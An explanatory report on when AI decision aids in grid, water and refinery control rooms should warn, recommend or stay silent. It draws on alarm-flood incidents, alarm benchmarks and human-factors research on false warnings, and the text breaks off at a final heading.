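# When AI decision aids in utility control rooms should recommend, warn, or stay silent

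## What control-room operators do and what an AI adviser adds

Electricity grids, water networks and process plants such as refineries run day and night. In each, a few operators in a control room monitor the system's measurements and step in when a problem is developing. Utilities and plant owners are starting to give these operators *advisory systems*, meaning AI software that advises them but does not itself operate equipment. The software reads the same measurements as the operators and forecasts problems. Its designers must decide when it should send nothing, when it should warn of a problem and when it should propose an action. That depends on what the operators can already see, what they can do from the control room and how much time they have. All three differ between grids, water networks and refineries.

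### The grid

The transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to regional networks. The industry calls the company that runs it a "transmission system operator". Here, "operator" means the person at the desk, and "grid company" means the company.

Operators work through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the hardware and software that collect measurements from distant equipment, display them and carry commands back. Control centres need someone present 24 hours a day. Operators monitor the balance of generation and demand, fault signals and the heat load on lines, among other things, according to *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020).

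*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists three limits that operators must maintain at all times. Voltage must stay within about 10% of its nominal value. Generation must match demand to keep the frequency at 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America, and a deviation of roughly 2 hertz would probably bring the whole grid down. No line may carry more power than its metal can withstand.

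A grid is congested when the power flowing through part of it exceeds, or is about to exceed, what the lines there can safely carry. Heat in a line rises with the square of the current, so a line at 120% of its rated current gives off 44% more heat than at its rating. The heat makes the metal expand and the line sag. If the line sags far enough, current jumps to the ground. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Disconnecting the line protects it, but the power then shifts to neighbouring lines and may overload those too.

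Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits even after the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. For example, two identical parallel lines might each have a limit of 100 megawatts and carry 60. Both readings are normal, but if lightning takes out one line, the other has to carry 120, so the operator needs to act before that happens. Much of an operator's work is preparing for faults like this, most of which never happen.

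The things an operator can do about congestion go by the name of remedial actions. Kelly and colleagues rank them from cheapest to dearest:

- switching lines in or out
- splitting or joining the busbars at a substation (the conductors where its lines meet), which reroutes the power
- redispatch, meaning orders to some power stations to produce more and others less
- disconnecting customers

The operator can switch lines and substations by remote command, but has to instruct another company to change generation. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a Swedish thesis on control-room work, describes Nordic grid companies activating one type of balancing reserve mainly by telephone, with automation on the way. Any action has to resolve the congestion without causing a new problem elsewhere on the grid, as Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017) point out in *Introducing machine learning for power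 system operation support*.

The time available to respond to a problem varies widely. Protection equipment disconnects a faulty line within milliseconds, without human involvement. A line can usually carry an overload for a short while as the operator looks for a remedy. Switching is quick, but starting up a power station can take a few hours, so an operator who will need one for the evening peak may have to decide in the early afternoon.

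*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators' work from inside RTE, the French grid company. Each operator monitors dozens of screens and has forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours. When operators suspect a problem, they mostly devise remedies themselves and test them in a simulator, relying on their experience of that part of the grid. Learning a different part can take months. According to the operators and other specialists Svensson consulted, a more volatile power system has already shifted the work from monitoring towards action.

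### The water company and the process plant

A water control centre runs at a slower pace. Operators decide which pumps to run, how high to fill a tank and how much alum (a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together) to dose. These examples come from *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of large American utilities. SCADA is the normal tool here too, and 93% of North American water utilities have it. Small industrial computers in the field handle part of the routine automatically. Operators can typically start pumps, move motorised valves and change dosing rates from the desk, but a burst main or a hand-operated valve needs a crew on site.

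Storage gives operators time to respond. A tank holding 4,000 cubic metres of water will last eight hours if it drains 500 cubic metres an hour faster than it fills. Some problems leave far less time. A large pipe burst can drop the pressure in a district within minutes, and badly treated water is hard to recover once it has left the treatment works.

In a refinery or chemical works, the operator sits at the console of a distributed control system, the plant's counterpart of SCADA. Automatic control loops hold temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at set values. The operator changes those values, starts and stops pumps, and radios a colleague outdoors to turn valves that have no motor. If a vessel has room for ten more cubic metres and gains one a minute, the operator has ten minutes to act before a separate safety system automatically shuts the unit down. The shutdown protects people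 and equipment. But it can stop production for days, and restarting is one of the riskier things a plant does, so most of the operator's value lies in the minutes before a shutdown.

### What the advisory system adds, and its three choices

All three rooms already have alarms, which are signals from the conventional alarm system that a measured value or a device needs a timely response. That system typically compares one measurement with one fixed limit. An advisory system can combine many measurements and project them forward, so it can detect a problem while every value is still in range, as in the case of the two parallel lines.

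An AI adviser can also search for remedies. Kelly and colleagues argue that a real grid has too many possible switching actions for operators to simulate in the time they have, so operators rely on past experience and leave cheap options unused. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) goes through candidate actions, checks whether the grid would still meet the N-1 rule after each one, and projects the likely effects. The operator then confirms one or none. The assistant produces recommendations in less than three seconds, which leaves the operator most of the available time to judge them.

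At any moment such a system can do one of three things. *Silence* means that it sends nothing unasked, though it may keep a record or answer questions. A *warning* is an unasked message that a problem exists or is coming, with no proposed action. A *recommendation* proposes one or more specific actions. These invented cases show how the three might look:

| Setting | Silence | Warning | Recommendation |
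|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A line will reach 90% of its limit at 18:00 and then ease; the N-1 rule holds | "If line A trips after 17:00, line B will overload" | "Split the busbar at substation C before 17:00" |
| Water | Flow into a district is slightly up, as on any warm evening | "Flow into the north district is rising and pressure is falling: probable burst" | "Close valve 12 and feed the district from the east tank" |
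| Process plant | A temperature is drifting and its control loop is correcting it | "This vessel will reach its shutdown level in about ten minutes" | "Cut the feed by 15% and start the standby pump" |

A system needs to know more to recommend an action than to warn of a problem. The water warning is right if there is a burst, but the recommendation also requires that valve 12 can isolate the burst and that the east tank holds enough water for the district. A system that is good at spotting bursts but poor at choosing valves should therefore warn operators without recommending an action.

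The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids, distinguishes three modes of operation for AI: active control, co-pilot and decision support. Software in active control operates equipment itself, so when to address the operator is at most a side issue. That issue is central for decision support, and also for co-pilots that advise while a person makes each decision. Here, "advisory systems" means decision-support systems and co-pilots of that kind.

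### The four outcomes of a warning decision

Each time an advisory system either warns or keeps silent, the result falls into one of four boxes.

| | A problem needing action exists | No problem needing action exists |
|---|---|---|
| **The system warns in time** | Correct warning | False warning |
| **The system sends nothing in time** | Miss | Correct silence |

A message about the filling vessel that arrives thirty seconds before the shutdown is effectively a miss, because it leaves operators too little time to act. If a line was going to overload slightly for two minutes and recover by itself, a warning about it is false even though the forecast was accurate, because operators didn't need to act.

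Filling in the table's boxes from a plant's records is harder than it looks. A warning that the grid breaks the N-1 rule is correct even if no component fails, because the rule concerns what would happen if one did. A good response also removes the evidence that a warning was correct. If the operator reads the warning and splits the busbar, the overload never appears, and the log shows a warning followed by normal operation. Anyone who counts that warning as false will tune the system to warn too rarely. The table also has no box for a correct warning about something the operator has already noticed, which takes attention and adds nothing.

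### How far utilities have adopted such systems

By late 2026 utilities were using AI widely, but little of it advised operators in the control room. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reported in October that electric utilities use it to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did. This is a serious gap for an advisory system, because a utility that cannot reconstruct why the system stayed silent cannot find out whether it should have advised or warned the operator.

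PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, held a meeting on AI in the same month. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), listed outage planning, forecasting, transformer health and operator training among the possible uses. Khan ruled out autonomous operation of the grid and called the operator's discretion "more important than ever". The only tool Khan described as already in use, HyperQ, reviews new power plants' applications to connect to the grid, which is office work rather than control-room work. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission was funding AI to support grid operators in real time.

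At least one such tool, GridOptions, is in service in Europe. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. Vendors offer others. EM-Power's *Optimizing Grid Operation* outlines a European industry plan with pilot projects through 2027 and full use only from 2030. The rules are also unsettled. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid companies, asked the European Commission for clear liability rules for control-room AI and for guarantees that it supports operators rather than displacing their oversight.

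Water is further behind, though the data are weak. Of the 49 utilities that answered the American survey, which predates ChatGPT, 12 had used AI in some form and none had fully integrated it into operations. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), which draws on 100 professionals, still described adoption as "almost nonexistent", but it covered the upkeep of pipes and pumps, not control rooms. *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, from the equipment maker Xylem, reports more activity, citing Bluefield Research's count of 107 utility-led AI initiatives across several continents in 2025. However, Xylem has products to sell, and an initiative may be only a trial. Together, the figures are consistent with utilities running many experiments but having few systems that operators use routinely.

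### Why the choice is hard

Suppose an advisory system estimates the risk of a problem and warns operators whenever the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also interrupts operators with more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Unlike moving the threshold, better forecasting can reduce both missed problems and false alarms.

Needless messages and too much silence both do harm beyond the single case. Marot and colleagues describe operators already overwhelmed by information, and newer ones who concentrate so hard on an unfamiliar situation that they may overlook fresh information. Needless messages burden both groups, and after enough of them an operator has good reason to stop reading them. Too much silence lets problems through, and it may also mislead operators who expect to hear about trouble into thinking the grid is healthy. Marot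 and colleagues also fear that persuasive recommendations would lead staff to rely on the system and gradually lose their own expertise, with possibly catastrophic results when it fails. Psychologists call the immediate form of this reliance automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough checking against other evidence.

When to warn also depends on how much time the operator has to act. Waiting usually improves the evidence but uses up that time. If the tank holds eight hours of water, an advisory system can watch a doubtful reading for another half hour before warning anyone. If only ten minutes' worth is left, it has to warn on weaker evidence and will be wrong more often.

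## How alarm systems overload operators

Control room alarm systems often send more messages than operators can read, even before an advisory system is added. Most of these alarms are technically correct. The overload comes from how engineers set up each alarm and how one fault spreads through connected equipment.

### How an alarm arises

For a tank with a level sensor, an engineer chooses a *threshold*, say 90% full, and the alarm system compares every reading with it. When the level passes 90%, a new line appears in the operator's alarm list, usually with a sound, and the operator presses a key to acknowledge it. The alarm clears when the level falls again.

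Three further settings affect what the operator sees:

- The *delay* is how long the reading must stay past the threshold before the alarm appears.
- The *deadband* is the gap between the value that starts the alarm and the value that clears it. With a deadband of two percentage points, an alarm that starts at 90% clears at 88%.
- The *priority*, typically high, medium or low, indicates which alarm to deal with first.

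Poor settings can flood the alarm list even when a tank is operating normally. If ripples on the water move the reading between 89.8% and 90.2% three times a minute, and the alarm has no delay and no deadband, the tank produces 180 alarms an hour. Engineers call this a *chattering alarm*. The two-point deadband reduces it to a single alarm, and a 30-second delay removes that one too, because no ripple lasts that long. But the delay also means that the operator learns of a real overfill 30 seconds later, which hardly matters if the tank is hours from overflowing but matters a lot if it is two minutes away.

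A chattering alarm is one kind of *nuisance alarm*, an alarm that calls for no response. Another is the low-flow alarm from a pump that the operator has just switched off. A *standing alarm* stays on for hours or days, for instance while a pump awaits repair. It clutters the list, and while it is on, the same threshold can't alert anyone to a new problem.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator time to carry it out. By that test, "pump 2 has started" is not an alarm. Such notices still reach the alarm list, partly because adding an alarm in software costs almost nothing. The oil and gas producers' association IOGP warns in *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024) that alarms tend to multiply when nuclear plants convert to digital systems.

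### How one fault produces dozens of alarms

Good settings don't prevent a surge when something does break. In this invented case, a water pumping station loses its electricity supply:

| What happens | Alarms |
|---|---|
| The mains supply fails and the instruments switch to battery | 2 |
| Three pumps stop, each with a "stopped", a low-flow and a motor-drive alarm | 9 |
| Pressure in the outlet main passes a low and a very low threshold, on two sensors | 4 |
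| Chlorine dosing stops and its flow reads low | 2 |
| Two tanks downstream each show low inflow, low level and later very low level | 6 |
| Pressure falls at five points in the district | 5 |
| **Total** | **28** |

All 28 alarms are true, but only the mains alarm identifies the cause. The rest are consequences, changes of state, or repeats from a second sensor or a second threshold. IOGP lists all of these among the standard problems of alarm management. The alarms appear in the order in which readings cross thresholds and delays run out, so a pump alarm with no delay can come before the mains alarm that explains it. If a chemical store elsewhere starts leaking during the same minutes, its alarm appears in the same list as the other 28.

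The US Chemical Safety Board defines an *alarm flood* as more alarms than operators can effectively manage. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute for a major incident at a nuclear power station, which would leave an operator at most 1.2 seconds for each alarm.

### Milford Haven and Toledo

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A thunderstorm had disrupted the plant that morning, and staff had faced what HSE calls a barrage of alarms for the preceding five hours. Liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid eventually escaped from the pipework leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. According to HSE's full investigation report, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the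 explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

The alarms were only part of the cause. The summary of HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a modification made without assessing its consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control-room screens gave no overview of the process. Fewer alarms would have given the operators time to think, but the valve reading would still have been false. A display comparing flow into and out of the vessel could have exposed the problem.

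Twenty-eight years later, a similar flood of alarms preceded a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, which killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) treats the alarm flood as a safety issue in its own right. Operators received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, during which several vessels overfilled. The brothers released the contents of one vessel to the ground, and the vapour ignited. The Board found that the excess alarms contributed to delays and errors in dealing with the overflow. Citing the Board's report, AIHA (2024), an American association for workplace health specialists, gives a peak of 281 alarms in ten minutes.

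### What the benchmarks measure

The benchmarks for such figures come mainly from two documents. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, publishes a guide called EEMUA 191. The guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), came out in November. The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes the American standard, ISA-18.2. An international standard, IEC 62682, covers the same subject.

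Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing from the energy industry's professional body, sets EEMUA's recommendations beside the averages in three industries:

| | EEMUA recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average standing alarms | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

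A rate of 144 alarms a day is six an hour, or one every ten minutes. All three documents also give 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, according to *Alarm management by numbers*, an article by the control-system maker Emerson. The article adds that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, so they are informed rules of thumb, and 12 an hour is not a measured limit at which human performance breaks down.

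The alarm targets for normal operation are achievable. Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) covers 37 operator consoles. About a third had fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation, and another quarter had one or two. Honeywell found that the limit of ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset was much harder to meet.

A monthly average can also hide a flood. A target of 144 alarms a day allows 4,320 in a 30-day month. A console could take all 3,712 of Toledo's alarms in one night, receive about 20 a day for the rest of the month, and still meet the target. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board told the refinery not to measure alarm performance by a single monthly average. It also asked ISA to add targets for individual floods to ISA-18.2, covering their number, duration, alarm count and peak rate. ISA has agreed, according to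 the Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025).

Alarm counts also depend on whether they are taken before or after filtering. *Control Room of the Future* (Kelly, 2024) reports that systems at AEMO, which operates Australia's main electricity grid, logged 8.8 million alarm records in two months of 2023. That is roughly 144,000 a day, a thousand times EEMUA's figure. But most were notices about communications and computer systems, and filters kept low-priority records off the operators' screens. One company's raw log therefore can't be meaningfully compared with another's filtered list.

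Even a careful count of the alarms that reach an operator is a poor measure of workload. Ten repeats of the same pressure alarm may take a few seconds to dismiss, while one alarm for a burst main can lead to twenty minutes of telephone calls. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* notes that most standards and guidelines concentrate on alarm load and few consider what operators do in response. It proposes judging alarms instead by how informative they are and whether operators can act on them.

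A low alarm count does not mean the system is safe, either. Kelly reports that the Australian team first looked for incidents by searching for spikes in alarms. Some major incidents had no large spike, and the important alarms were hard to identify without detailed analysis. The team had more success starting from the operators' incident logs and working back to the alarms.

### Northumbrian Water's alarm project

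Northumbrian Water, which serves 2.7 million customers in the north of England, is trying to reduce its alarm load with AI. Each operator in its control room handles about 45 alarms an hour, with peaks of 200, according to *Reducing alarm overload in water networks with AI and machine learning* by Softwire, the software company developing the system. A team of two handled less than half as many 20 years ago. Regulators have since required more monitoring, and therefore more sensors, but the team is no larger.

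Softwire compares Northumbrian Water's average alarm load with a "recommended 30" an hour but gives no source for that number. EEMUA 191 treats 12 an hour as the manageable maximum. Northumbrian Water's average is one and a half times Softwire's figure and nearly four times EEMUA's.

Northumbrian Water announced in May that the project, Smart Alarm Management (SAM), had won £1.6 million from an innovation fund run by the water regulator Ofwat (*Innovation continues to thrive in the North East*, 2026). EEMUA and two other water companies are partners. SAM will use machine learning to rank alarms and group them by root cause. Generative AI will then gather related information and recommend an action. An event that used to fill 20 lines could appear as one item, with a priority, some history and a proposed response.

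Softwire reports that clustering cut alarm volume by 75% in a proof of concept on Northumbrian Water's data. That figure compares the number of grouped items with the number of original alarms, so 100 alarms became about 25 items. If the cut applied evenly, an average hour would fall from 45 alarms to 11 items, just inside EEMUA's maximum, and a peak hour would fall from 200 alarms to 50 items.

None of this shows that the groups were right. A program that put a whole day's alarms into one group would cut the volume by more than 99% but be useless. In the pumping-station example, software that groups alarms by time might treat the chemical leak as part of the power failure, since both happened within the same few minutes. This mistake would slightly improve the volume figure, but the operator would see one item, recognise a power cut and send an electrician.

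Software that groups alarms from old records can use every alarm in an event, but in live use it must decide after the first two or three whether to wait for more or show a group whose apparent cause may change as the operator reads it. To judge SAM, one would want to know how often it groups unrelated alarms, how many urgent alarms end up below the top line, and how long operators take to find them, none of which the 75% figure measures.

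### SEA-IT

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US Department of Energy laboratory, is developing a similar tool for electricity grids, the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT). *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) lists a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour among the problems the laboratory wants to solve. SEA-IT places alarms on a map and adds a priority and a time for action.

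In Kroposki's example, an operator who suspects a wider event asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. It draws on an alarm database and operating instructions, and returns three findings, each with a yes-or-no question:

- Many substations have lines down and are sending no measurements. Restart the data link?
- Transmission lines are overloading. Recalculate the power flows?
- Frequency is falling. Change the output of power stations?

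It also forecasts higher demand in two hours and points to the procedure for a possible energy emergency. This is much easier to read than hundreds of alarms, but the three questions look alike even though their risks are very different. Changing generation affects the grid, while recalculating power flows does not. The missing measurements also cast doubt on the other two findings, so the operator should probably deal with the data link before answering the question about power stations. A plain list of yes-or-no questions doesn't show that the other findings depend on those measurements.

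*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes SEA-IT as having a dashboard by June 2026 and running on an AI model on the utility's own premises. American security rules for grid control systems keep it out of the cloud. Choi also lists obstacles, including a lack of training data, caused by confidentiality agreements, and extreme cases that were not in a model's training data. Neither Kroposki nor Choi reports test results, so SEA-IT so far shows what designers intend rather than what helps operators.

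### When an adviser adds to the load

SAM and SEA-IT aim to show the operator fewer items, but an adviser can easily add more. Emerson's *Ovation AI Alarm Insight Agent* describes a product that leaves the existing alarm display unchanged and writes guidance on every alarm, explaining what is happening, why it matters and what to check first. If each note were 50 words long, an operator with 45 alarms an hour would have 2,250 more words to read, which would take about ten minutes. At 200 alarms an hour, reading the notes would take most of the hour. Emerson also advertises summaries of alarm floods and evidence for removing nuisance alarms. These could save more time than the notes take to read, but only if operators no longer have to work through the original list as well.

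Warnings can pile up in the same way, because an adviser uses the same measurements as the alarm system. After the power failure at the pumping station, software that forecasts each tank and each district pressure separately could add seven correct warnings to the 28 alarms. A utility that tracked only false warnings would find no problem, even though its operators had a quarter more messages to read while responding to the failure.

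A designer should count every message that reaches the operator, from both the alarms and the adviser, before and after installing the adviser. The adviser should also check which alarms are already on the screen and send only information those alarms don't give. At the pumping station, it might send a single warning: "Mains failure at the station; the north tank will be empty by 16:40."

### Removing, grouping and re-ranking alarms

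Reducing the existing load is the other half of the job, and engineers have three main ways to do it.

Removing an alarm saves the most attention. For chattering alarms, it is also the obvious first step, because a deadband or a short delay needs no AI and engineers can check the new setting against old records. They can also delete alarms that have no defined response, or suppress an alarm only in certain conditions, such as a low-flow alarm while a pump is off. But an alarm that is useless on most days may occasionally be the only sign of trouble. Conditional suppression also requires accurate data on the plant's state. At Milford Haven, a rule that relied on the valve's reported position would have used a false reading.

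Cutting alarms sharply can also weaken operators' *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening in the plant, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and companies struggle to do that while preserving situation awareness. A run of minor alarms from one part of a plant may require no action but still help an experienced operator sense where trouble is building.

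But leaving nuisance alarms in place is also risky, because operators may turn off every alarm. Before a gas well blew out at Pryor Trust in Oklahoma in 2018, both the day and the night driller had turned off the entire alarm system. IOGP thinks they probably did so because it would have produced many non-critical alarms. Leaving it on might not have prevented the blowout, since the official investigation found that most of the alarms would have been unrelated to it.

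Grouping alarms by cause keeps them all available but hides most of them from view. It works well when one cause explains the whole group, but fails when the group includes an unrelated urgent alarm or the software names the wrong cause. Designers can reduce these risks by giving each group the priority of its most urgent alarm and alerting the operator again whenever a new high-priority alarm joins. This offsets some of the reduction in alarm volume, which is a good reason not to make lower volume the goal.

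In a flood, re-ranking alarms has nearly the same effect as removing them, though it sounds the safest because every alarm stays on the list. If an operator can deal with ten alarms in ten minutes and 281 arrive, the operator probably won't read any that the software ranks below tenth. The software's training therefore matters a lot, because software trained on which alarms operators answered in the past will push down the ones they used to overlook, including any they should have answered.

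## How operators respond to warnings that are often wrong

Operators who notice that most of a decision aid's warnings are wrong may start to ignore all of them, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. This can happen even if the aid adds little to the alarm load. Software that sends 30 warnings a day adds about a fifth to the 144 daily alarms that EEMUA recommends as a maximum, but if the problem it looks for is rare, perhaps one or two of those 30 warnings will be right. The strength of the effect depends on how often the warnings are right and whether operators can check them.

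### Trading misses against false warnings

A detector that warns whenever a risk score passes a threshold makes errors because the scores of real problems and normal cases overlap. For instance, a burst main and a hot evening both raise the flow into a district. *Signal detection theory* describes this overlap with two rates. The hit rate is the share of real problems that trigger a warning, and the false-warning rate is the share of normal cases that do.

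Suppose a detector catches 95% of problems and gives a false warning in 2% of normal cases. If its scores for problems and for normal cases follow bell curves of the same width, those two rates determine the rates at every other threshold. Raising the threshold until only 0.1% of normal cases trigger a warning cuts the share of problems caught to 73%. Lowering it until the detector catches 98% of problems raises the false-warning rate to 5%.

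Improving both rates takes a detector whose scores overlap less, perhaps because it has an extra pressure sensor or a better model. The usual measure of overlap is *d′*, the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-warning rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The example detector has a d′ of 1.64 + 2.05, or about 3.7. A detector with a d′ of 4.7 could catch 95% of problems with a false-warning rate of 0.1%.

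*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, 2026) reports that the only guidance on where to set the warning threshold is the assumption that people weigh missed events and false alarms equally. That assumption fits a refinery badly, because an overfilled vessel is far worse than an unnecessary look at a screen.

### Why warnings about rare problems are mostly wrong

Operators see a detector's warnings and find out how many were right, but they don't see its hit rate. The share of warnings that are right is called the *positive predictive value*. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) assume that operators can learn this value from experience, but not the technical rates behind it.

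Suppose that one check in 1,000 has a real problem, and the detector makes 100,000 checks:

- 100 checks have a real problem, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 checks are normal, and the detector warns on 2% of them, or 1,998.

That makes 2,093 warnings, of which 95 are right. The positive predictive value is 4.5%, although the detector catches nearly every problem and is rarely wrong about a normal case. With p for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-warning rate, the general formula is:

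positive predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The table keeps the hit rate at 95% and changes the other two numbers.

| Base rate | False-warning rate 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 32% | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 32% |

Cutting the false-warning rate to a tenth would raise the share of warnings that are right about as much as if the problem were ten times as common. The hit rate has little effect, since catching all 100 problems instead of 95 would raise that share only from 4.5% to 4.8%. At the stricter threshold, with a false-warning rate of 0.1%, 42% of warnings would be right, but the detector would miss 27 of every 100 problems. Even the better detector, with a d′ of 4.7, would be wrong about half the time it warned.

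The base rate also explains why a detector can look excellent in a trial and poor in service. If half the cases in the trial are real problems, 98% of the example detector's warnings will be right.

A warning that is right 4.5% of the time can still be worth sending when the chance of a problem is otherwise only 0.1%. An operator who checks every warning will find a real problem about once in 22 checks, which is a good use of time if a check takes a minute and the problem is a burst main. But the warning only helps if operators are still checking after 21 false ones.

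### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two kinds of trust in a warning system. *Compliance* is the operator's tendency to respond when the system warns. *Reliance* is the tendency to assume that all is well when it is silent. In principle, false warnings should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If a system never misses a burst but often gives false warnings, operators should doubt its warnings and trust its silence.

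*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people treat the two separately. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge made deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range 40 times over 80 half-minute trials, and students had to press a key each time. One group had no help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right in 60% of trials, and these students knew which kind of error to expect.

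| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false warnings | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False warnings | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Students' d′ in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

False warnings hurt performance on the gauge task more than misses did. Students whose aid was prone to false warnings took 1.69 seconds to respond even when a warning was correct, compared with 0.91 seconds for unaided students on the equivalent trials. The students with this aid responded to 93% of correct warnings and 35% of false ones, which suggests that they were usually checking the gauge first. Students whose aid was prone to misses responded to every correct warning and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

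A less expected result was that, during silence, users of the false-warning-prone aid tracked the target in the joystick task worse than users of the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. They could safely have ignored the gauge at those times, since the aid never missed a failure. False warnings had reduced reliance as well as compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false warnings are so noticeable that people come to see the whole aid as error-prone, and that the interruptions themselves may have been disruptive.

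That second explanation is hard to rule out because the aid prone to false warnings sounded 72 times and the other only eight, so the experiment compared frequent warnings with rare ones as well as false warnings with misses. The groups were also small. And the aid prone to false warnings was still right 56% of the time it sounded, compared with 4.5% in the example above.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler's 2024 dissertation on how people use such aids, describes a simulated flight task that Dixon and Wickens ran with ten system failures and either five false alarms or five misses. The two kinds of error had largely separate effects. In another experiment, by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. Manzey and colleagues, however,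 list *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, among the studies in which one kind of error affected both compliance and reliance. It seems safe to expect false warnings to damage compliance. Whether they generally do more harm than misses is still open, and the answer must depend on how serious the consequences of a miss are.

### Answering warnings as often as they are right

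In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied how many warnings people answer when they can't tell which are right. They interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a habit called *probability matching*. The other 10% answered all the alarms or none.

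Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if both errors are equally bad. When 75% of alarms are true, answering every one is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching could be far worse in a plant. If the positive predictive value were 4.5%, an operator who matched it and couldn't tell true warnings from false ones would answer about four of the 95 real problems that the detector had caught.

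Manzey and colleagues found that averages can give a false impression of matching. In their first experiment, 56 students in a simulated chemical-plant control room decided whether to rework containers that an alarm had marked as faulty. The detector always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Only the base rate of faulty containers changed, which gave positive predictive values from 10% to 90%. Students practised with feedback and then saw the true figures.

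When 10% of alarms were right, the average student answered about 16% of them by the second half of the experiment. When 70% or 90% were right, students answered nearly all. Average response rates appeared to roughly match the alarms' accuracy, but individuals behaved very differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and three answered practically all. A utility that measured only its average response rate could overlook an operator who had given up on the adviser.

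In this experiment, ignoring alarms that were usually false also maximised students' scores and left them more time for their other task. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for either kind of error, and they had no other evidence about a container. Control-room operators have far more to lose from ignoring a real problem, and they can usually check other evidence.

When the second experiment let students check each alarm against other data, the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. Making the checks more laborious did not reverse this. But students ignored more alarms when they had another task to do, so checking may protect less against the effect when a control room is busy.

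Schuler's pooled results from 22 studies also show that people check warnings more when the warnings are less reliable. Each ten-point rise in positive predictive value (the percentage of warnings that are right) went with a rise of about seven points in the share of warnings people followed without checking and a fall of about five points in the share they checked. Checking became the more common response when fewer than about 70% of warnings were right, although only three articles supplied the data on checking. Most warnings about rare problems are right far less often than that, so designers should expect operators to check them and should make checking quick.

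### Crying wolf outside the laboratory

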